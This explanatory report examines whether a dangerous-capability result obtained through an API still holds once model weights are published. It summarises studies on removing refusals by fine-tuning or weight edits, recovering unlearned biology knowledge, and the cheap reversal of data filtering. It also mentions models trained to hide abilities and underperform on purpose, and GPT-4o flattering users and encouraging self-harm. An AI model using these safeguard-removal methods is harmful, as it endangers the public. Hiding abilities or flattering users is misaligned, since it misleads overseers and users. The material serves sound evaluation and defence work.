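# Whether a dangerous capability result still holds when access to an AI model widens

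## Access, safeguards and capability thresholds

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and report whether a model stayed below a limit they set in advance. Suppose a model stayed below the limit when customers could reach it only through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model on the developer's machines. The developer now wants to publish the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model answers. Anyone could then download the model, run it and change it.

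There are good reasons to publish a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, points out that open weights let people study and build on models they could never afford to train, and keep sensitive data on their own computers. But publication changes the conditions under which the model is used, so whether an earlier dangerous capability result still holds depends on what the testers did to the model and on what the public will be able to do to it that API customers could not.

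### What a test measures and what a threshold triggers

A dangerous capability test measures how well a model performs tasks that would matter to someone planning serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, describes one for biological weapons. Domain experts wrote questions about five stages of the work, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory steps. Testers also check whether the model can use tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. The scores are proxies because nobody makes a weapon. OpenAI decides in advance what score would be concerning, and may follow such a score with slower checks such as expert probing or wet-lab studies. A group of company leaders then judges from all the evidence whether the model has reached the threshold.

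A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer promises extra safeguards. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering cycle without human intervention once someone connects it to equipment. A below-threshold result is a finding that a model, as tested, did not reach such a level.

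OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model that crosses the High threshold, and must guard the model's weights more tightly. At Critical, the obligations begin during development, whatever the release plans. They came into play in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and planned outside tests with government agencies and safety organisations. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one form of training for its latest models and an indefinite hold on its largest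 planned training run, though the company also cited a separate security incident as a reason. Some Astra training continued under the new controls. Doubt about a threshold was enough to trigger restrictions on development. A below-threshold result spares a developer that disruption and expense, which is a good reason to examine closely how the testers obtained it.

A threshold also leaves open the question of marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that an open model adds very little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available elsewhere. That argument depends on what other models and tools can already do, and a developer can make it about a model on either side of a threshold.

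### Safeguards and access regimes

Developers use two kinds of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights, so that the model itself refuses harmful requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. System-level safeguards surround the model and include classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account bans. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes system-level safeguards for Fable 5, one of the company's strongest models. Smaller AI systems watch for sensitive biology requests, and the requests they block go to a less capable model. Many legitimate biologists get the weaker model too, which Anthropic foresaw and accepted so that it could offer Fable 5 to everyone else.

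The access regime, meaning what users can do with a model, determines which of these protections a user meets. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a spectrum from fully private models to releases that include the training data and code. The spectrum has no separate step for access with fewer filters, although this kind of access has become important. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing defensive or biomedical work can apply for Mythos.

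| Access regime | What the user can change | Which safeguards remain | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | The wording of requests and whatever settings the application offers | Model-level and system-level | Yes, for one account or for everyone |
| API | Also the standing instructions, the tools and software around the model, and the number of automated attempts | Model-level and system-level | Yes |
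| API with fewer filters, for approved users | The same as with an ordinary API | Those the developer has not lifted, usually with identity checks and monitoring | Yes, including the approval |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also the model's behaviour, by training it on the user's own data | System-level; refusals may weaken | Yes, including access to the customised model |
| Open weights | Everything: the weights and all the software around them | Model-level only, until someone removes them | No |

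The steps between the rows are uneven. In the first four rows, the model runs on the developer's machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what this allows a host to do: monitor usage, limit its rate, spot odd activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, cut off a user, or retire the model. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone running the model can trivially switch it off.

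Hosted fine-tuning lets users alter the model's behaviour, which makes worse misuse possible than a plain API does, as Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* acknowledges. But Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, also fairly points out that the provider can still monitor customers and revoke their access.

"Everything" in the last row also needs qualifying. The largest open models take serious computing power and skill to run, let alone retrain, so Tse and colleagues think the risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. They add that this protects less than it seems to, because one competent team can remove the refusals and upload the altered model for people without those skills to download.

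### Getting the most out of a model

A test result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or training. A model that fails a hacking exercise with one attempt and a text box may pass with fifty attempts, a command line and software that lets it work in steps. OpenAI asks its testers to approximate what the relevant adversary could extract, and it ties their effort to the access users will have, so if the company plans to release the weights, the testers should also fine-tune the model.

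Refusals can make a model's score on a dangerous capability test misleadingly low. An ordinary chat model may decline to explain how to rescue a failing culture of a dangerous bacterium. The grader then marks the answer wrong, even though the model might have been able to answer correctly. Testers avoid this problem by using a helpful-only variant, a version of the model that rarely or never refuses. Because this variant attempts the question, its score gives some evidence of the model's knowledge.

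Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. A clinic might fine-tune a model on its old case notes so that new drafts match the house style. With hosted fine-tuning, the clinic has the model trained on the developer's servers and uses it there, without receiving the weights. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals, sometimes by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that harmless, commonly used training data can weaken them. Fine-tuning can also add knowledge the model lacked. A model that complies with every request but knows little virology would be of little help to a bioterrorist, but training it on virology papers might make it more useful. Testing a helpful-only variant therefore covers only part of what an attacker could do with the weights.

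Adversarial fine-tuning tests a model by training it as an attacker might, to remove its refusals or increase its dangerous capabilities. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning and did it to its gpt-oss models before publishing their weights in August 2025.

### Why publication cannot be undone

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had told the company that they made the decision because of a technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the technique was narrow and the order mistaken, but it switched off both models for every user that evening, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). By 1 July the government had relaxed the controls and Fable 5 was available again worldwide, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models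 are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic could carry out the order, but if it had published the models' weights, it could have done little more than stop offering the download.

Casper and colleagues draw the same contrast within a single company. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chat product, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It has no such remedy for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hundreds of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed have appeared since its release, by the count of Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

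Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misusers. A determined person will still find a copy that another user saved or re-hosted. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Theft can also put an unpublished model beyond its developer's control, though the *International AI Safety Report* cites no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

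OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because methods for drawing out ability keep improving. If a new method reveals more in a hosted model than the testers saw, the developer can test again and tighten the filters, or withdraw the model while it does so. If the weights are public, the new method works on every copy in circulation. A developer that wrongly keeps a model closed loses some months of benefit and can still open it later, but one that wrongly publishes the weights cannot take them back. Some developers therefore widen access in steps. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote its framework jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI, let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 first, then broadened access and opened an API, and published the full weights last.

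### Lacking an ability and blocking it

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable 5, released in June 2026, would have guardrails to keep it from responding to certain queries, including some about cybersecurity. The chatbot would route those queries to an older model. Anthropic was releasing the same model under the name Mythos, with some of the safeguards removed. Contrary to the headline, Fable 5 therefore had cyber capabilities, but most users could not access them.

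Reports of test results often conflate two claims. The first is that a model cannot do a harmful task, even for someone who tries hard to make it. The second is that users cannot reach an ability the model may well have, because it refuses, a classifier intervenes, or the developer admits only people it trusts. In a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, the first claim supports an inability argument and the second a safeguards argument. Both claims can be true of the same product, and either can justify offering it through an API. If the weights are published, the inability argument may still hold, but the safeguards argument fails because users can train away refusals and run the model without the classifier or access limits. Publishing Fable's weights would therefore amount to publishing Mythos.

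The wording of a claim does not always show whether it is about a model's capabilities or its safeguards. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, which is clearly a claim about capabilities. The same document gives, as a possible claim about safeguards, that malicious users "cannot elicit the necessary capability", for example because the model refuses and withstands attempts to get around its refusals. Out of context, that phrase could be read as a claim about what the model can do.

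A score alone does not show why a model failed. If a model answers none of a hundred questions on weapons biology correctly, it may not know the answers, it may have refused to give them, or a filter may have blocked them. Running the same questions on a helpful-only variant with the filters off distinguishes a lack of knowledge from the other two causes. Even then, a model that fails without tools or further training may succeed with them. The *International AI Safety Report* defines capabilities as what a system can do "in specific conditions", and a finding that a model cannot do something depends partly on how hard the testers tried to get it to succeed.

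## When a below-threshold result carries over to wider access

Suppose an attacker has a fixed budget of money, skill and time. The access regime R determines what they can try, such as rewording requests, automating thousands of attempts or training the model on new data. Let C(R) be the highest score that any permitted approach within this budget could reach on a dangerous capability test. Developers need to know C(R), but nobody can observe it directly because testers see only the scores of the approaches they tried. C(R) can't fall when access widens, because the attacker can still use every approach that was permitted before.

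### The inference

Call the narrow regime R and the wide one R′. They might be an API and open weights. The argument has four steps:

1. Everything a user can do under R is also possible under R′. Someone who has downloaded a model can still type in the questions that an API customer would send.
2. An attacker with wide access can therefore copy the best approach that narrow access allows, and reach the same score.
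3. So the best score under wide access is at least as high: C(R) ≤ C(R′).
4. If C(R′) is below the capability threshold, C(R) is below it too.

A sound below-threshold result for open weights therefore also covers the API. But if C(R) is below the threshold, C(R′) may be on either side of it, so a below-threshold result for the API does not cover open weights. A model that reaches the threshold through an API will also reach it once its weights are public, so the developer does not need another test.

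The fourth step needs an upper bound on C(R′), a figure that the attacker's best score cannot exceed, but tests supply lower bounds. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model that completes a task has shown it can do at least that much, while real-world users may get more out of it than the testers did. To treat a low score as an upper bound, the developer must also assume that the testers came close to the best that an attacker could do.

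Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want developers to state this premise openly and defend it. Without a defence, they argue, nobody should infer anything about the model beyond the specific tests. They think developers can defend it for misuse by people, though testers may need more access than users get. For example, testers might get fine-tuning and a model without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored API. This helps because testers with wide access can search a larger set of approaches than API customers can, so by the inequality their best score is a cautious estimate of C(R). Barnett and Thiergart are less hopeful about harm that a model might do on its own initiative, partly because such a model could underperform on purpose.

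Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, came close to testing the inequality. They used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, each given training meant to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. They attacked every version with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering, which means changing the model's weights or internal states. On 64 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of the suppressed knowledge as the best prompt attack. They also tried an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team could not see beforehand. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 versions.

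The inequality holds despite the few exceptions, because someone who has the weights can also use prompts, so C(R′) cannot actually be lower than C(R). Where a prompt attack scored higher, the fine-tuning attacks had missed part of what the model could do. The same happened with the original Llama model, before any suppression. It scored 70% without an attack, 75% under the best prompt attack and 71% under the best tampering attack. A tester who wants a bound for open weights should therefore run the prompt attacks too and keep the highest score. All this evidence comes from one family of small models, and Che and colleagues caution that other models may behave differently.

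### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the threshold is 50 correct answers. A model with its safeguards on refuses 40 of the questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right, or 60%. The developer reports a score of 36, well below the threshold.

The refusal-corrected score, which counts only the questions the model answered, is 60%. If the model would do equally well on the questions it refused, it would score 60% without refusals and exceed the threshold, even though its knowledge would be the same.

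That assumption may not hold, because the refused questions are unlikely to be a random sample. They are probably the ones that sound most like weapons work, and they could be harder or easier than the rest. Judging from the safeguarded test alone, the score without refusals could be anywhere from 36, if the model knows none of the refused answers, to 76, if it knows them all. It would reach 50 if the model could answer 14 of the 40 refused questions, or 35%, well below its success rate on the questions it answered. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, recommend discarding outputs in which a model did not attempt the task, but add that the evidence gets weaker as the number of discarded outputs grows. With 40 refusals in 100, rerunning the whole test on a helpful-only variant is better than estimating the score from this one.

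Suppose a weaker model's helpful-only variant scores 44, which is 6 points below the threshold. The developer can reasonably offer this model through an API with fewer filters, since removing refusals and classifiers does not bring it to the threshold. Publishing the weights would also let attackers train it. If fine-tuning adds g points, the result supports open release only if g is less than 6. The helpful-only test does not measure g, so the developer has to measure it by adversarial fine-tuning or find some other good reason to think it is small. If the fine-tuned model scores 47, the case for open release still holds. If it scores 52, the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability, though it might still offer the model behind safeguards.

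The six-point margin is also small statistically. If the 100 questions are a random sample of the tasks that matter, the standard error on a score of 44 is about 5 points, so the test can barely distinguish a true score of 44 from a true score of 50. Sampling error alone could account for the whole margin, even if nobody fine-tunes the model. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points.

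### Four starting results

A developer that wants to widen access usually has one of four results. The table applies when the model scored below the threshold and the people who will use it have no better methods or resources than the testers had.

| What the testers ran | Decisions the result supports | Decisions that need more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model with all safeguards on | Continuing to offer the same product with the same safeguards, if the testers also tried to get round them | Loosening any filter or refusal, hosted fine-tuning, open weights |
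| The model with classifiers off and refusals still trained in | Loosening or removing the classifiers in a chat product or API | Offering a version that refuses less, hosted fine-tuning, open weights |
| A helpful-only variant with classifiers off | Any hosted access without fine-tuning, including fewer filters for approved users | Hosted fine-tuning and open weights, unless other evidence shows that training adds less than the remaining margin |
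| An adversarially fine-tuned model with classifiers off | Hosted fine-tuning, open weights and all narrower access | Release to attackers with better data, tools or computing power than the testers had |

The first row supports very little, and may not even support conclusions about the product the developer already sells. C(R) for an API includes whatever an attacker can get by breaking the safeguards, so the testers have not estimated it if they only asked the questions and recorded the refusals. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that testers who want an upper bound on risk use models without mitigations that suppress their capabilities. Outside evaluators often don't have access to such a model. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the safeguards on a deployed product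 can hide the model's full capabilities from them, and limits on the number of requests may keep them from collecting enough answers for a statistically meaningful result.

The second result comes from a test that switches off the classifiers but leaves the model's own refusals in place. Developers could easily misread it as a test "without safeguards". In the example, the score of 36 might come from such a test, in which case the developer would learn nothing about the 40 questions the model itself declined. The result does justify removing the classifiers, because API customers would then use the same model the testers used. Once customers can fine-tune the model, its refusals may weaken and the result no longer applies.

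When the tested model is a helpful-only variant, refusals don't explain a low score, and the remaining question is how much capability further training can add. A provider that offers hosted fine-tuning still has its classifiers and can inspect the training data, so it may be able to base a safety argument for the service on those safeguards, even if it has never tested what training does to the model. That argument would need its own evidence, and the helpful-only score would be only part of it.

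Only the last row can support an inability argument for open weights. Tse and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a policy perspective. They would assess a closed model as its provider deploys it, and an open model by what a well-resourced group could extract from the weights through fine-tuning. They say an open model therefore crosses a given threshold at a lower level of as-released capability. In the example, if removing refusals and fine-tuning together add 20 points, a model that scores 30 as released is already at the threshold of 50. A developer that tests the fine-tuned model directly has already counted those 20 points, so it should lower the threshold only for some other reason, such as the larger number of people who could misuse an open model.

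### Regimes that do not nest

The inference depends on its first step, that everything possible under narrow access is also possible under wide access. This is true of many pairs of access regimes, but not all. For example, approved users of an API with fewer filters can avoid some classifiers but cannot train the model, while customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can train it, but the provider's classifiers may still screen its outputs. Neither group can do everything the other can, so a result for one service does not cover the other. A test of an adversarially fine-tuned model with the classifiers off covers both, because the testers can train the model and use it without filters.

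A hosted product may come with tools, such as web search, a place to run code, or licensed databases, that a person doesn't get by downloading the weights. The weights alone could then score lower than the hosted product, even though the person who downloads them has more control over the model.

The difference can be large when a model lacks knowledge that a tool can supply. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Brien and others on a model that was ignorant of biological threats. The model could still answer questions about them effectively when given a source containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. Testers who ask such a model to answer from memory will underestimate what it can do with a search engine. It is less clear how well the model would do on complex real-world tasks. Human experts search better than novices, and more knowledgeable models may too,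 but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test in large models.

Attackers can also attach their own tools to an open model. A free browsing program may do most of what the hosted search tool did. If the attacker can rebuild every useful tool within budget, the regimes nest again and the inequality applies. Testers should therefore give the open model the best tools an attacker could plausibly assemble. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a related precaution that OpenAI took when it studied its gpt-oss models before publishing them. OpenAI compared them with other open models and also with Perplexity Deep Research, a hosted product apparently built on the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing added. It included this product to estimate how much such additions could improve an open model's performance.

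### Attackers with different budgets

C(R) also depends on the attacker's budget, and the inequality compares two regimes for the same attacker. In practice, widening access often changes who the attackers are. For example, a company might test for misuse by a lone novice because only vetted customers can reach its API. If it then publishes the weights, a government laboratory can download them too.

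Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups that could use a frontier open model. Ordinary users do not alter the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tricks. Skilled developers have a single server and freely available fine-tuning tools. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build elaborate software around it. Well-resourced actors match the model developer's own team in expertise, data, money and computing power. A provider can limit a hosted service to some of these groups, but it cannot limit who uses open weights.

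How hard testers should try to elicit a dangerous capability depends on which attackers they are considering. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, accepts limited elicitation for unsophisticated attackers and calls for a more thorough search as attackers become more capable. This is sensible for a hosted model but needs correcting for an open one, because an ordinary user can download a version that a professional team has altered and benefit from the team's work. Unless testers have reason to think that no capable team will share its version, they should match such a team's elicitation effort even when assessing the risk from unsophisticated attackers.

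Attackers with little money can also fine-tune models. Casper and colleagues point out that even when a model resists thousands of steps of harmful training, running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether the need for suitable training data holds attackers back. Frontier models, however, can be so large that someone with a few hundred dollars may be able to send many requests through an API but be unable to run the same model at home. For this person, open weights give less access than the API until another company hosts the model cheaply.

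### Better elicitation after the test

An upper bound can also become outdated. Even when access and budget stay the same, C(R) can rise because attackers may later find a better approach. OpenAI's practice of treating a one-time result as a lower bound allows for this. So does Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which warns that a new technique may reveal, after wide deployment, that the model was released with too few safeguards. It adds that there is no natural place to stop, since some further improvement is always possible, and it leaves open how much effort is enough.

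Fine-tuning gets closer to a model's full capability than prompting does, but it can also fall short. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide certain abilities by imitating a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning generally recovered these abilities without the password, and it sometimes recovered other hidden abilities too, even ones locked with a different password. But they warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when testers have no high-quality demonstrations to train on, which could easily happen if the model is better at the task than the people writing the demonstrations. A low score after fine-tuning is therefore weaker evidence than usual that a model lacks an ability in the most worrying case, where the model knows more than the experts testing it.

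How much this matters depends on whether the developer can respond. Suppose again that adversarial fine-tuning brought a model to 47, with the threshold at 50. If the model is hosted, the 3-point margin only has to cover improvements in elicitation until the next test. The developer cannot recall open weights, so the same margin would have to cover every later improvement. A score of 47 can therefore be low enough to justify offering hosted fine-tuning but not releasing the weights.

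### Whether the capability belongs to the model

A developer might argue that a model either knows how to make a nerve agent or does not, and that publishing the weights does not change the weights themselves. On this view, a finding that the model lacks the knowledge should hold under any form of access, so there is no need to consider access regimes separately.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin offer an account of capability that supports much of this. They take a language model to be its weights and architecture, and treat filters, prompts and surrounding software as background conditions. A model has an ability if there is some set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries", where trying means only that the task is the best explanation of its output. Their running example is a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and keeps that skill in a badly lit room. A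 perfect content filter, like the bad light, masks an ability without removing it, so taking the filter away gives the model no new ability.

OpenAI's policy contains a similar presumption. If a model has not crossed the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for versions that it fine-tunes, compresses or distils from that model, unless there is reason to believe capability has risen significantly.

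Safeguards also make little difference to the score on some tasks. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a phishing email is an ordinary email. The harm lies in the linked page or the attachment, which the model never sees, so it has no grounds for refusing. They say much the same about biology, where most of a would-be terrorist's questions would be about general laboratory work. They conclude that safety depends mostly on the setting in which people use a model, which is compatible with treating its abilities as properties of the model itself.

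The objection is right about capability, but it overstates what a test establishes. On Harding and Sharadin's account, one set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds is enough to show that it has an ability. To show that it lacks the ability, testers would have to rule out every such set, and they can try only a few. Their finding that the model failed under those conditions still holds when access widens. Support for the broader claim that it cannot do the task at all depends on how thoroughly they searched for conditions in which it succeeds. The model that scored 36 in the example already had the ability, but the testers had tried only the conditions in which refusals hid it.

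Fine-tuning weakens the objection further. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between tuning a model and training a new one from the old weights, so for them a fine-tuned model is a different model. An attacker who trains published weights on virology papers ends up with a model that the developer never tested, and even a perfect finding about the original would not establish what the new one can do. OpenAI's presumption does not cover the attacker's model, because it applies to versions that the company makes itself and lapses when there is reason to expect a significant gain, such as training designed to increase a dangerous ability.

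The amount of training matters as well. If a model needs only a little fine-tuning to succeed, Harding and Sharadin take that as indirect evidence that it already had the ability, and they suggest using the computing power required as a rough measure of how hard the ability is to bring out. A developer can report that computing power alongside the score. A model that stays below the threshold after a day of training on one server might still cross it after a month on a thousand chips, so only the larger test tells a developer much about what a well-resourced attacker could do with the same weights.

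## How much removing safeguards and fine-tuning change the result

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can change the model, and how far its score could rise depends mostly on why it was low. Removing refusals makes a model far more willing to help but barely changes what it knows. If the developer suppressed dangerous knowledge after training, a little fine-tuning brings most of it back. Knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data is harder to restore, though the computing may still cost less than a hundred dollars.

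### Removing refusals

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested open models from Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families before and after removing their safeguards. The models ranged in size from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

The study measured knowledge and willingness separately. To measure knowledge, it used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The testers recorded which of the four options the model rated most probable, which gave them an answer even when the model would have refused. To measure willingness, they asked 1,111 open-ended questions about weapons and cyberattacks and counted how often the model complied. They multiplied accuracy by the compliance rate to get a rough estimate of "effective dangerous capabilities". The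 safety gap is the difference between this estimate before and after the safeguards are removed.

The table shows the biology results for models fine-tuned on 51 examples of complying with harmful requests. The last column is the product of the published accuracy and compliance rates.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Product, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 1% → 33% |
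| Llama 3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 2% → 47% |
| Llama 8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0% → 53% |
| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 15% → 64% |
| Llama 405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 3% → 68% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 38% → 23% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% → 67% | 75% → 79% | 50% → 53% |
| Qwen 7B | 75% → 75% | 43% → 98% | 32% → 74% |
| Qwen 32B | 81% → 82% | 20% → 95% | 16% → 78% |
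| Qwen 72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 18% → 77% |

Removing safeguards did little to raise accuracy. Across all three subjects and every removal method, the largest gain was four points, in the smallest Qwen model, and no other model gained more than two. Some scores fell by as much as nine points.

The safety gap generally widens with model size, as Dombrowski and colleagues conclude, but not at every step. It is slightly smaller for the 70B Llama model than for the 8B one, because the original 70B model complied with 18% of the dangerous requests. Much of the widening in the Qwen family occurs because the smallest original models complied with about three quarters of the requests, which left few refusals to remove. The score after removal is therefore a better guide than the gap to the risk of publishing a model. A developer that tested only the original Llama models would have found scores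 between 0% and 15%, with no sign that the largest model had far more knowledge than the smallest.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples also lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by between 5 and 23 points. Another method, which edits the weights without any training, left quality almost unchanged and raised compliance on the biology questions to at least 98% in every model of 7B parameters or more that it was tried on. A tester who uses a crude method may end up with a weaker model than a competent attacker would, and so report too low a score.

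Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals just as much by accident. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples that contained only safe answers, the 8B Llama model complied with 86% of the dangerous biology questions, up from almost none. So even a hosted fine-tuning provider that rejects every harmful dataset cannot assume that a fine-tuned model will still refuse dangerous questions.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, including some with defences against tampering. It tried 40 settings for each attack and kept only results in which the model's general-knowledge score fell by no more than a tenth. Every model could be pushed above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. Without the limit on lost ability, some attacks badly damaged the model. One version of Qwen3-8B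 became highly compliant, but its general-knowledge score dropped from 59% to 18%. A low dangerous capability score from a model in that state would be worthless as evidence, so testers should report general ability alongside it.

In preliminary runs, larger models were no more resistant to the attack. It reached 0.86 on a 32B Qwen3 model and 0.93 on a 70B Llama-3 model, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 on the 8B versions. Hossain and colleagues studied only defences that rely on refusals.

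These results give little reason to worry about the few extra points a model might score on biology questions once its refusals are removed. They don't show how much a model could learn if an attacker trained it on virology papers, because the 51 examples of compliance teach it to answer and contain almost no biology. The largest models had also already scored around 85% on the biology questions, which left little room to measure improvement.

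### Recovering suppressed knowledge

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge itself from a trained model, a technique called unlearning. Che and colleagues attacked 65 versions of Llama 3 8B made with eight unlearning methods. On ordinary tests, the methods worked very well. The best version from each method scored between 24% and 32% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 70% for the original model and 25% for random guessing. Even the strongest prompt attack raised none of these eight versions above 39%.

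Tampering undid most of this. Six of the eight versions still wrote fluently, and their scores rose by 31 to 47 points, to between 57% and 71%. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 updates to the weights and 128 examples. One method resisted tampering much better, with a score of 36%, but it had ruined the model's fluency.

Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 50% and tests the version that scored best on removing knowledge while keeping general ability. It scores 26%, apparently a comfortable 24 points below the threshold, but 66% after tampering. Tampering undid most of the effect of unlearning, so the original model's 70% was a much better forecast of what an attacker could get.

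Adversarial fine-tuning takes effort, so testers would like to predict its results from easier tests. Che and colleagues compared how much knowledge each of 11 attacks recovered across the 65 versions. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation, which suggests that many attacks exploit the same weaknesses. Disturbing a model's internal states, deleting some of its weights and fine-tuning it on harmless text tended to succeed on the same models as prompt attacks. A tester could use these forms of tampering to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. But with four attacks as predictors, adding tampering results raised the correlation with the worst prompt attack only modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83.

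The two attacks that fine-tuned models on biology papers had different effects from all the other attacks, and from each other. A model that withstands pruning or harmless fine-tuning may still be vulnerable to adversarial fine-tuning, and withstanding one fine-tuning method doesn't mean it will withstand another. Developers should therefore test a model against several fine-tuning attacks before releasing it openly.

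### Filtering the training data

A developer might instead claim that its model's weights are safe to publish because it filtered dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learned it. This inability argument is more plausible than the same claim about unlearning, because a filtered model should have little hidden knowledge to recover. In the University of Oxford's announcement of one study, co-author Stephen Casper made a strong version of the argument, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

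In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some were trained on all the data. For others, a filter first removed documents containing terms linked to biological threats. In its strictest form, the filter removed about 8% to 9% of the total. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. On the threat-related questions, they scored at chance level when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options.

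O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology papers related to the filtered subject. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text restored none of the missing knowledge. That is an advantage over refusals and unlearning, especially for a model that many customers will adapt for ordinary purposes.

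The paper is more cautious than the announcement and calls 10,000 steps a modest amount. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run would cost about $50 and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. Filtering combined with a further defence kept models from using dangerous text supplied in the prompt, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text at once.

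One argument is that the harder part of retraining a model may be getting suitable data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. This is a reasonable point about a lone attacker, unless a better-funded group shares its retrained model.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested the durability of data filtering in protein models. These models learn patterns in protein sequences much as language models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations, for example. Developers usually publish the weights, and some exclude viral data from training as a precaution. Scale, an AI company, had reported with university partners that harmful knowledge may persist in Evo 2, a DNA model trained on filtered data. But nobody knew how well Evo 2 would have performed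 without filtering. Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

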